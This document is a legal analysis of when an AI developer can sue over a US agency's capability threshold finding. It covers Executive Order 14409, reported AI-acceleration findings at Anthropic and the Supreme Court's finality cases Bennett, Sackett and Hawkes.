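# When an AI Developer Can Challenge a Capability Threshold Finding in Court

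## What a capability threshold finding is and why the timing of a lawsuit matters

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which extra duties, reviews or restrictions should begin. A threshold finding is an official determination that a particular model has crossed one. Two thresholds recur in the American debate of 2026, one for skill at cyberattack and one for the automation of AI research. A developer that disagrees with a US agency's finding may want a federal court to correct it before a restriction follows. Whether a court will hear the case that early depends mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which most challenges to federal agencies proceed, and on how the finding affects the developer's legal position.

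A threshold for cyberattack can take the form of a description or a test score. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used a description covering models that could power serious offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. As a stopgap, it also used a figure for computing power, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI written while the order was in force, weighs the two approaches. A developer can count operations, and can estimate the total before training starts. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms make the figure obsolete. A capability test measures risk more directly, but someone has to run it and judge the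 result, and a developer would dispute that judgment.

The automation of AI research is even harder to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for it in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. No single test can measure that doubling. An evaluator has to choose a measure of progress and a baseline period, then decide how much of any speed-up to credit to AI and how much to extra staff or chips.

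### Setting a threshold, applying it and acting on it

A threshold is a level that an official sets for all models. A finding applies that level to one model. A restriction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to hold back a release or obtain a licence. The three are roughly like a speed limit, a radar reading and a ticket, and a driver ordinarily contests the reading by contesting the ticket.

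The three acts can come in a different order or from different offices. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed to obtain government records, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that led to the worldwide suspension of two Claude models. The directive came seven weeks before the deadline for setting the federal cyber threshold.

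Findings also differ in their consequences. An agency may publish a test result only as information, or use a finding to decide which models qualify for a voluntary programme. A legislature can also make duties begin as soon as an official signs the finding, as the European Union has done for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer has a much stronger case for immediate review when the finding itself triggers duties.

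### Executive Order 14409

The present federal scheme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and that was printed in the Federal Register. Section 3 gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to carry out two tasks. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) was responsible for the War Department's share, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for Homeland Security's.

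Under section 3(a) they must develop and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the President's assistant for science and technology, the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. The order does not define a covered frontier model, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress.

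Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework. Through it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered frontier model, under confidentiality and security terms, for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

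The 30 days therefore end at a limited release to selected partners, which can come earlier than the public launch.

Two other clauses limit the order's legal force. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The developer of a covered frontier model therefore has no duty under the order to hand it over or delay its release. Under section 5(c), the order "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" that a party could enforce against the United States. A developer therefore cannot sue on the order itself, for example because officials kept a model for 40 days. Presidents routinely include such disclaimers, which do not affect claims based on a statute or the Constitution.

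It remains unclear who decides whether a given model meets the threshold. "Such a determination" most naturally means the choice of threshold, since the preceding text calls for no other determination. But the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads the passage as having the NSA Director designate the models. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the Director's power as deciding when to share assessments. Section 3(b) has developers engage "the Federal Government" without naming an office. In PBS coverage of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary design but worried about the order's vague description of how models are selected.

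The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests frontier models. The Budd letter concerned reports that the Center had been told to stop publishing its results.

### The framework is still secret

The White House met its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to Axios a day later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. If the report is right, the working definition is broader and looser than the cyber benchmark in the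 order.

The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what outsiders could not tell from its absence. Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. No later release is known.

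The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. If that description is accurate, officials were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework. Threshold findings, or something close to them, therefore probably exist in correspondence that only the government and the labs have seen.

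Protect Democracy objects in its complaint that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." A developer that has received a message from officials about a finding is better placed than the public, because it can show the message to a judge. But officials share the threshold only as they see fit, so the developer may have to contest its score without knowing the threshold.

The nonprofit also alleges that the programme is a de facto regulatory regime, and Conner's full title calls it a de facto licensing system. The White House described it at the signing as a process for labs to share models voluntarily. This disagreement matters for when a developer can sue, because a finding that leads in practice to a compulsory hold looks far more like a reviewable decision than one that leads to an invitation.

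### Private findings at Anthropic

The most prominent capability findings of November 2026 came from outside government. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

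Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An official applying a twofold threshold to these data could defend a finding that it had been met or that it had not, and a court would struggle to call either finding irrational.

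METR and Anthropic differed over an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's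 research. A government that wrote a threshold of this kind would have to choose which of the two the threshold covered.

Although these findings carry weight, a court cannot review them under the APA because no agency acted. METR is a private body, Anthropic (2026) describes its safety policy as voluntary, and the benchmarking in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. If an agency later relied on METR's figures to make its own finding, any challenge by the developer would be to the agency's finding, and METR's work would be part of the evidence behind it.

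### The route to court

Two provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) largely determine whether and when a developer can sue. Under 5 U.S.C. 702, a person wronged or adversely affected by agency action can seek judicial review, and the government waives its immunity from suit if the person does not ask for money damages. Under 5 U.S.C. 704, unless another statute provides for review, the person can challenge only final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in court. A court can review a preliminary or intermediate step only when it reviews the final action.

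The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains how courts have interpreted these words. The President is not an agency, so a developer can use the APA to challenge what agencies do under Executive Order 14409, but not the order itself. The developer must also identify a specific action that harms it, and cannot challenge a whole programme. Some courts have held that publications and press releases are not agency action at all, which would make it harder to sue over a published test result.

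Three requirements then govern whether the developer has come too soon:

- **Finality:** the agency must have completed its decision, and the decision must have legal effect.
- **Ripeness:** the court considers whether the dispute is fit for decision now and what hardship the parties would suffer if they had to wait.
- **Standing:** the developer must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the agency caused and that a ruling would probably cure.

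The requirements are distinct, but a finding from which nothing follows is likely to run into trouble under all of them.

### What early and late review are worth

A developer that cannot get early review of a finding that triggers legal duties must either comply with duties it believes are unlawful or ignore them and find out in a penalty case whether they are lawful. Delay also does more harm in this industry than in most. Protect Democracy's complaint describes developers releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a judgment issued two years later might concern a model that nobody sells any longer, and the court might dismiss the case as moot. Customers and investors may react to the finding as soon as they hear of it.

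Waiting to sue can also benefit the developer. The agency may never act on the finding, in which case the developer avoids the expense and conflict of a lawsuit. If the agency does act, the court will have a fuller record and a concrete injury to consider. A developer that sues on a thin record and loses on the merits creates a precedent that the agency can use in later cases.

Agencies usually prefer late review. Capability tests change quickly, and an evaluator who has to defend each provisional score before a judge will produce and share scores more slowly. Courts have accepted a general version of this argument in the ripeness doctrine, which exists partly to keep them out of "abstract disagreements over administrative policies". But early review can also help agencies. An early ruling that an agency's testing method is lawful would protect every later restriction that relies on the method.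 A voluntary scheme also needs developers to submit unreleased models, and they may be less willing to do so if they have no way to correct a mistaken finding.

No known court decision settles whether a capability finding is final agency action. Lawyers have to reason from cases about other kinds of findings. The Supreme Court's leading cases, *Bennett v. Spear*, *Sackett v. EPA* and *Army Corps v. Hawkes*, arose from an irrigation project and two wetlands disputes.

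## The Supreme Court's test in Bennett, Sackett and Hawkes

### Bennett v. Spear: a finding sent to another agency

The test for final agency action comes from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), which began as a dispute over irrigation water. The Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a federal system of lakes, dams and canals in northern California and southern Oregon. A federal agency whose plans may harm an endangered species has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which replies with a written assessment called a biological opinion. In 1992 the Bureau notified the Service that the project might affect the endangered Lost River and shortnose suckers. The Service concluded that long-term operation of the project was likely to jeopardise both fish. It proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs as an alternative, and the Bureau said it would comply.

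Keeping more water in the reservoir for fish would leave less for farms, so two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches sued the Service and the Secretary of the Interior, but not the Bureau, which would hold back the water. They alleged that no available evidence showed that the fish were declining or that higher water levels would help them. The government replied that the biological opinion was not final, because it did not settle how the Bureau would allocate the water. The Bureau had no legal obligation to adopt the higher levels, and even if it adopted them, it could allocate the remaining water as it chose.

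Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that this argument confused finality with causation. Whether the Service had caused the ranchers' loss was a matter of standing, and the Court had already decided that point for the ranchers. Finality depended, as a general matter, on two conditions:

- **First condition:** the action "must mark the 'consummation' of the agency's decisionmaking process" and must not be "of a merely tentative or interlocutory nature".
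- **Second condition:** either "rights or obligations have been determined" by the action, or "legal consequences will flow" from it.

An interlocutory step is one that an agency takes on the way to a later decision. Satisfying either half of the second condition is enough, so an agency can meet it without ordering anyone to do anything.

The government did not contest the first condition. The biological opinion met the second because it came with a statement that worked as a permit. It let the Bureau "take" the fish, which includes harming or killing them, only if the Bureau followed the Service's terms. The Bureau was technically free to ignore the Service, but anyone who knowingly took an endangered fish outside those terms risked civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, criminal fines of up to $50,000, and up to a year in prison. The Service had therefore altered "the legal regime"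 under which the Bureau worked.

The Court distinguished two earlier cases in which it had found no final action. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Secretary of Commerce had given the President a census report that had "no direct consequences" of its own. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), officials had given the President a list of military bases to close, and he had complete discretion to accept or reject the list.

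A developer is in a similar position to the ranchers in Bennett when one agency makes a threshold finding and another imposes the restriction. Suppose the Director of the NSA told the Commerce Department that a model had crossed the cyber threshold, and a statute barred Commerce from licensing the model's export except on the Director's terms. The developer could argue from Bennett that the finding was already final, even though the Director had sent it to Commerce. If the Director instead sent the finding to the President, who could act on it or ignore it, the government would rely on Franklin and Dalton to argue that it was not final.

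### Sackett v. EPA: a finding inside an order

*Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) concerned a two-thirds-acre house lot near Priest Lake in Idaho, separated from the lake by several built-up lots. In 2007, the owners, Michael and Chantell Sackett, spread dirt and rock over about half an acre to prepare for building. Some months later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent them a compliance order.

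The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants, including fill, into "the waters of the United States" without a permit. The EPA stated in the order that the lot contained wetlands next to the lake, that the Act therefore covered the lot, and that the Sacketts had violated the Act. It directed them to restore the land immediately under an EPA plan and to give officials access to the site and their records. The order combined a finding with a restriction. The Sacketts, who did not believe the Act covered their land, asked for a hearing, and the EPA refused. When they sued, two lower courts dismissed the case because they read the Act to bar any suit until the EPA went to court to enforce the order.

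The Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $37,500 a day for each violation. According to the government, that rose to $75,000 for a person who had also disobeyed a compliance order. At that rate, a 30-day delay would have exposed the Sacketts to as much as $2.25 million in penalties.

Justice Scalia, again writing for a unanimous Court, found that the order had "all of the hallmarks" of finality. It determined obligations, since the Sacketts now had a legal duty to restore the land and give the EPA access to their records. It also had two further legal consequences. It exposed the Sacketts to double penalties, and it made it harder for them to get a permit from a different agency, the Army Corps of Engineers. Once the EPA had issued a compliance order for a property, the Corps would not process a permit application for it unless doing so was "clearly appropriate". The Court accepted the government's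 position on both consequences without deciding whether it was correct.

The government contested the first condition, noting that the order invited the Sacketts to "engage in informal discussion" of its terms and to report any inaccuracies. The Court replied that this invitation did not entitle them to further review, and that the "mere possibility" of an agency changing its mind does not make a final action non-final. The government also argued that the order was only a step in the EPA's deliberations, since the agency would have to go to court to enforce it. The Court answered that the EPA had finished deciding whether the Sacketts were in violation, and that whether it was confident enough to sue, which it might still have to decide, was "a separate subject".

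Sackett is the only one of the three cases in which the Court had to resolve a dispute over the first condition, because the government conceded that condition in Bennett and Hawkes. The ruling helps a developer when an agency issues a threshold finding and then offers to discuss it. It helps less when the agency has labelled its score preliminary and is still running tests, because the EPA had stated its conclusion without qualification and had nothing left to decide.

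The government's last argument was that compliance orders bring quick results through voluntary compliance, and that the EPA would issue fewer of them if recipients could sue. The Court accepted that this might be true, but said it would be true of every reviewable agency action. It described the APA's presumption in favour of review as "a repudiation of the principle that efficiency of regulation conquers all". William Funk, an administrative law scholar, wrote in 2016 that the ruling in effect denied the EPA the ability to "extort compliance" with its orders. An agency could make the same argument about capability tests, and the developer could give the Court's answer.

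The holding may be narrower than it first appears. Justice Ginsburg joined on the understanding that the Sacketts were challenging only the EPA's authority over their land, on which the agency had ruled definitively. Whether they could also have challenged the terms of the restoration plan at that stage was, in Ginsburg's view, still open. A developer relying on Sackett would therefore be on firmer ground disputing that its model falls within a threshold than disputing the details of a safety plan. (In a second case of the same name, in 2023, the Court held that the Act did not cover the Sacketts' lot.)

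### Army Corps v. Hawkes: a finding that ordered nothing

Unlike the Sacketts, the three companies in Hawkes faced no order and no daily penalty when they sued the Army Corps of Engineers. They mined peat in Marshall County, Minnesota, and owned a 530-acre tract with enough high-quality peat to extend their nearby operations by 10 to 15 years. Part of the tract was wetland, so in December 2010 they applied to the Corps for a permit. Officials signalled that the process would take years and be very expensive. The companies expected to spend more than $100,000 on the required assessments alone. In one study, the average individual permit cost $271,596 and took 788 days.

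The Corps tells landowners whether the Clean Water Act covers their property by issuing "jurisdictional determinations". A preliminary determination advises that regulated waters *may* be present, while an approved one states definitively whether they are. In February 2012 the Corps issued an approved determination that the Act covered the tract, citing a "significant nexus" between the wetlands and the Red River of the North, about 120 miles away. The companies appealed within the Corps. The division commander sent the matter back for more fact-finding, but the Corps reached the same conclusion. The companies then sued under the APA. The district court dismissed the case, and the court of appeals reversed.

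The government argued that an approved determination was advice, because it did not order the companies to do anything or change whether the Act applied to their land. In May 2016 all eight sitting justices of the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven of them, briefly explained why the first condition, which the government had conceded, was met. The Corps makes an approved determination after extensive fact-finding, ordinarily stands by it for five years, and describes it in its own regulations as final agency action. The Corps can revise a determination based on "new information", but the Court called this a common characteristic of agency action.

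On the second condition, that the action have legal consequences, the Court began with the effect of a negative determination. The Corps and the EPA share enforcement of the Act, and under their memorandum of agreement a final determination binds the government for five years. A negative determination therefore gives the landowner a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from enforcement so long as stated facts hold. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), the determination protects the owner from government civil enforcement for five years and limits the owner's potential liability. An owner who receives an affirmative determination does not get that protection. The APA defines agency action to include denying relief as well as granting it, so the Court treated withholding the safe harbour as a legal consequence in its own right.

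The peat companies had no safe harbour before or after they asked the Corps for its view. On this reasoning, a party can suffer a legal consequence by not getting something that a different answer would have given it.

The Corps also pointed out that the Clean Water Act does not mention standalone determinations, and that if the Corps had not chosen to offer them as a service, landowners would have had to wait for a permit decision or an enforcement case. "True enough," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, but this "count your blessings" argument did not defeat a right to review under the APA. The Court also held that neither waiting for an enforcement case nor completing the permit process was an adequate substitute for suing immediately.

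### Frozen Food Express and the three concurrences

The most disputed paragraph of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Hawkes* says that the result "tracks the 'pragmatic' approach" the Court had long taken to finality. It cites *Frozen Food Express v. United States* (1956), in which the Interstate Commerce Commission had issued an order stating which farm products truckers could carry without its permission. The order did not itself regulate any particular trucker, but it warned truckers that they risked criminal penalties if they carried other goods without authority. The Court held that they could challenge the order immediately. In *Hawkes*, the Court reasoned that an approved determination similarly warns landowners that they risk significant criminal and civil penalties if they discharge without a permit.

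Miriam Seifter, in SCOTUSblog's *Narrow loss for the government in Clean Water Act finality case* (2016), asked whether such a warning would have been enough without the safe harbour, and found the Court's single paragraph unclear on the point. The Court did not accept the government's attempt to limit *Frozen Food Express* to orders that work like rules for a whole industry. Seifter observed that if a warning alone were enough, courts would struggle to separate reviewable determinations from the advice agencies routinely give. Justice Kagan raised the same problem at oral argument.

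The concurring opinions show how little the justices agreed on beyond the result:

- **Justice Kagan** joined the majority in full but called the memorandum of agreement "central to the disposition of this case". The determination was final because it settled whether the government was bound for five years.
- **Justice Ginsburg** joined everything except the reliance on the memorandum, which the parties had barely briefed and which the government read differently. For Ginsburg the determination was final without it, being "definitive" rather than "informal" or "tentative" and having an immediate practical impact.
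- **Justice Kennedy**, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, also accepted the whole majority opinion but was troubled by the government's claim that it could revoke the memorandum whenever it liked. Kennedy thought the Court right to treat determinations as binding, because in many cases that would bear on whether the Clean Water Act gave landowners due process.

The memorandum was a weak basis for the ruling. The government argued that it covered only "special cases", not ordinary determinations like this one. The Court disagreed in a footnote, because the text made "[a]ll final determinations" binding. According to SCOTUSblog, the government's lawyer told the justices at argument that if the government had to lose, it would prefer to lose on the memorandum, because the agencies could easily issue a new one.

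Officials designing a capability test could use that remark to avoid early review by stating from the outset that the agency's findings bind nobody. A developer would then have to rely on the warning and on Justice Ginsburg's reasoning. But a disclaimer that lawyers produce only after the agency has been sued may not help, because in Hawkes the Court read the memorandum for itself and gave no weight to the government's account of what it meant.

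### How closely a capability finding resembles the Hawkes determination

Hawkes is the most useful of the three cases for a developer contesting a threshold finding with no order or permit attached. Bennett involved something close to a permit, and Sackett involved a direct command. In Hawkes, the Army Corps of Engineers only classified a piece of land. It investigated the physical facts and announced that the tract met a legal definition, much as an agency might test a model and announce that the model exceeds a cyber threshold.

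Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, much as a landowner may ask the Corps whether land contains regulated waters. If the developer sues over the answer, the government may well argue that it never had to offer this service and that nobody had to use it. Hawkes is a direct answer to the first point and a fairly good answer to the second, since the Corps also issued determinations at the owner's request.

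The likeness is weakest on the question of what the definition is for. "Waters of the United States" marks the reach of a statute with criminal and civil penalties, so it mattered a great deal to the peat companies which side of the line their land was on. "Covered frontier model" marks only the reach of a voluntary framework. How far Hawkes would carry the developer depends on the law surrounding the finding. Suppose that Congress made it an offence to release a model above a cyber threshold without a licence:

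- If a finding that a model was *below* the threshold protected the developer from enforcement for a year, the opposite finding would deny it that protection. The majority's main argument in Hawkes would apply almost unchanged.
- If findings bound nobody, the developer could say only that the agency had warned it of a prosecution. Frozen Food Express and Justice Ginsburg's opinion would support review, while Justice Kagan's would give the government a strong reply.
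- If Congress had passed no such law, as is the case with the current cyber threshold, the warning would have no penalty behind it. Even the broad reading of Hawkes would then give the developer little help.

The peat companies could read the regulation defining waters of the United States, the regulation describing approved determinations as final, and the memorandum making them binding. The White House framework is unpublished, so a developer may not know whether it contains anything like that memorandum. If it does, the developer's case for immediate review would be much stronger than the text of the executive order suggests. A developer taking part in the framework should therefore ask, before submitting a model, what a finding below the threshold would commit officials to.

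A model is also harder to classify for five years than a field, because a developer can retrain it or attach new tools to it, and a tester can get a higher score from the same model by prompting it better. An agency could reasonably limit its finding to one version, tested in one way, on one date. This would not by itself make the finding tentative, since the Corps could also revise its determinations on new information. But it would make a long safe harbour unlikely, and a developer loses less from an adverse finding if a favourable one would have given it only a short safe harbour or none.

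The legal standard in Hawkes was imprecise. Justice Alito had called the reach of the Clean Water Act "notoriously unclear" in Sackett, and the Corps had found a connection between a Minnesota bog and a river 120 miles away. None of the justices treated the difficulty of the science or the vagueness of the definition as a reason to postpone review. An agency would be unwise to expect that it can stay out of court because a capability test is technical.

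### Whether "pragmatic" finality survives Bennett

The word "pragmatic" matters to a developer because a threshold finding may drive away customers and investors without changing the developer's legal position. Such effects counted for more under the Supreme Court's approach before 1997. In *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"*, a briefing for Congress, Sheffner (2018) writes that courts applying the older test asked whether an action was definitive and had a "direct and immediate" effect on the complaining party's day-to-day business. In Sheffner's account, Bennett effectively replaced that test, but the Court has continued to use the older language alongside the newer. Whether practical effects still count, and where they belong in the analysis, appeared to be open questions.

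*Pursuing Pragmatic Finality in Agency Action* (Hickman and Thomson, 2017) describes the Court in Bennett (1997) as "[p]urporting to synthesize existing doctrine rather than chart a new course". The word "purporting" leaves room for doubt about whether the synthesis was faithful. If Bennett only restated the earlier cases, a litigant can argue that cases such as Frozen Food Express are still good law and that judges should read Bennett's two conditions in their light. Justices Kagan and Ginsburg disagreed on roughly this point in Hawkes, in footnotes about Bennett's effect on the older decisions.

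Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the second condition is nearly the same as the test that separates binding rules from non-binding guidance. Guidance therefore fails it almost by definition, and courts cannot review guidance before an agency enforces something, however strongly it affects people in the meantime. Hylas does not want judges to review everything early, because agencies need room to experiment. He proposes that judges insist on a legally binding action if a court could order the agency to finish on the ground of unreasonable delay, since the plaintiff will then get a decision to challenge later. If no court could do so, judges should ask whether the agency's supposedly temporary practice follows consistent criteria, and treat it as final if it is "practically binding".

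This proposal would suit a developer under the present federal scheme. No known statute requires the government to complete a finding about any particular model, so a court would have little basis for ordering it to finish. The developer could instead try to show that officials consistently treat models above the threshold the same way, for example by insisting on early access and approving the partners who may use them. Most of the evidence would be in the government's correspondence with AI labs. But this is a student note's proposal for reform, and a judge would be free to disregard it.

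Lindsay (2018), in *Timing Judicial Review of Agency Interpretations in Chevron's Shadow*, defends the second condition on historical grounds. Lawyers writing around the time the APA passed in 1946 broadly agreed that legal consequence was the central test of whether a court could review an agency's action. Lindsay therefore argues that academic critics who want to drop the condition appear to have "missed the mark". The same lawyers thought that a party could not challenge an agency's mere interpretation of a statute before enforcement, because the interpretation could never bind a court.

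Lindsay argued that this had changed under *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Because that requirement gave eligible interpretations legal force, they should count as final. Lindsay noted that without *Chevron*, such interpretations would not qualify for early review at all. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so on Lindsay's reasoning a developer now has a weaker claim to immediate review of an agency's announcement about how it *reads* a statutory threshold.

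Lindsay wrote about interpretations, but a tester who scores a particular model mostly decides facts, as the Corps did when it surveyed the bog. Judges still review an agency's factual findings deferentially, even after the end of Chevron. A developer could therefore argue that such a finding is final because it already affects the developer's legal position, since a later court will be slow to overturn it. None of the three decisions accepts that argument, and the government could answer that all evidence affects a later case in some way.

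Funk comes closest to the view that practical harm should be enough for court review. *Final Agency Action After Hawkes* (2017) finds the outcome of Hawkes unsurprising after Sackett, but argues that the majority and concurring opinions left much unsettled about the meaning of finality. Jotwell's review of the article, *Reviving and Refining a Pragmatic Approach to Finality* (2017), says Funk argues ably for allowing review based on practical impacts. The difficulty, which Justice Kagan saw at oral argument, is that almost any official statement about a company has some practical impact. A test that let the developer challenge a published benchmark score could also let every firm challenge a government report it dislikes. The argument continued after Hawkes, and Parsons wrote *The Substantial Impact Approach* (2020) after further disagreement between the federal appeals courts in Washington,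 D.C. and on the West Coast.

Lower courts have mostly continued to use both formulations. Syfert's *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co.*, a database entry that tracks later citations of the case, lists rulings from 2024 to 2026 that repeatedly recite the two Bennett conditions, and several of them also call the inquiry "pragmatic". The Supreme Court has left some room for change. It said in Bennett that the two conditions apply "[a]s a general matter", and it repeated that qualification in Hawkes, where it declined to decide whether an action that met only the first condition could ever be final. For now, a developer that alleges only lost sales is asking a court to go further than any of the three cases did. It has a better chance if it can tie those losses to a legal consequence, even a modest one such as not receiving a safe harbour.

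## Finding out which law governs review

*Bennett*, *Sackett* and *Hawkes* interpret the phrase "final agency action" in the APA, so they help a developer only when the APA governs its lawsuit. A lawyer must therefore first identify who made the threshold finding and under which statute. The message the developer receives may not include this information, in which case the developer should ask the officials for it in writing.

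### Findings by the President and by agencies

If the President personally finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer cannot challenge the finding under the APA. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, a census case, that the APA does not cover the President's actions, and applied the same rule in *Dalton v. Specter*, a case about military bases. In *The National Security Administrative State*, Donohue (2026) explains that courts can still decide whether a President has violated the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it rejected Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Courts cannot review the President for abuse of discretion under the APA, so a developer could not use the statute to argue that the President had relied on a badly designed test.

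An agency head's finding is usually open to an APA suit, even if the President asked for it. Donohue notes that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applies *Franklin* only where the law leaves it to the President to take the final step, the one that directly affects the parties.

The law is less clear when the President delegates a presidential power to an agency head. This may be the case under Executive Order 14409, which has the Director of the NSA determine the cyber threshold. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has not specified a statutory basis for the order's review framework. The government could argue that the Director is using the President's power and shares the President's exemption. Trial judges have disagreed about that argument in lawsuits over permits that the State Department issued, under an executive order, for oil pipelines from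 Canada. In 2009 a judge in Washington, D.C., treated one permit as the President's own act, but in 2017 a judge in Montana let an APA challenge to the Keystone XL permit proceed. A developer would have the stronger argument if the Director's finding took effect without the President's approval, because the D.C. Circuit's test depends on who takes the final step.

Being part of the War Department does not exempt the NSA from the APA. According to Donohue, the APA's definition of an agency leaves out courts martial, military commissions and military authority exercised in the field in wartime or in occupied territory. Testing a commercial AI model is none of these. The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its procedures for making rules and deciding individual cases. An agency performing such a function may not have to hold a hearing before it makes a finding, but a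 court can still review the finding. Judges may be reluctant, though, to second-guess officials who claim superior knowledge of a security threat.

### Special review statutes and partial exemptions

Congress sometimes replaces the ordinary APA suit with a special review statute, which requires challenges to a particular kind of decision to be filed in a specified court by a deadline. Donohue gives the example of the Secretary of State's power to designate foreign terrorist organisations. Congress copied most of the APA's grounds for setting a decision aside, and also told judges to consider whether the designation lacks support in the record or "in classified information submitted to the court". A judge can therefore rely on evidence that the designated group has never seen. Congress could use the same arrangement for findings based on a classified cyber benchmark. One of the supply-chain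 laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also has its own review provision.

A special statute may itself require a final decision, in which case *Bennett* can still matter. But the developer has to follow that statute's rules on who may sue, where and when.

Other laws exempt regulations from only part of the APA. One is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order used to make AI developers report to the government. Regulations issued under that Act are exempt from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which cover agency procedure. The exemption does not include sections 701 to 706, which cover judicial review, so a developer could still bring an APA suit over such a regulation.

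An exemption can also be complete but narrow. One provision of the U.S. Code exempts certain NSA powers from both the procedural and the judicial review sections of the APA, but those powers concern the security of the agency's own personnel. Congress evidently knew how to exclude APA review at the NSA when it wanted to, and a court would have little reason to extend this provision to the Director's findings about a private company's model.

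### The export-control exemption

For AI developers, the most important exemption is for export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports products or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

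Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5". The effects are as follows:

| APA sections | What they ordinarily provide | Position under section 4821 |
|---|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions | Do not apply |
| 552 | Public access to agency records, under the Freedom of Information Act | Still applies |
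| 553 | Notice and public comment before an agency makes a rule | Does not apply |
| 554 to 557 | Hearings and related rights in agency proceedings | Apply only under the two exceptions below |
| 558 and 559 | Limits on sanctions and licensing decisions, and the APA's relation to other laws | Do not apply |
| 701 to 706 | Judicial review, including the waiver of government immunity, the final-action rule and the grounds for setting a decision aside | Do not apply |

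The first exception, in section 4819(c)(2) of the U.S. Code, allows Commerce to impose a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record under sections 554 to 557. A company that Commerce accuses of breaking an export rule can therefore get a formal hearing inside the agency, but the exception does not make sections 701 to 706 apply. The second exception, in section 4843(c), covers enforcement of rules against taking part in foreign boycotts, which has little to do with AI.

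*Bennett* interprets section 704, which is one of the excluded sections, so a developer could prove that an export-control decision meets both of *Bennett*'s conditions and still have no claim under the APA.

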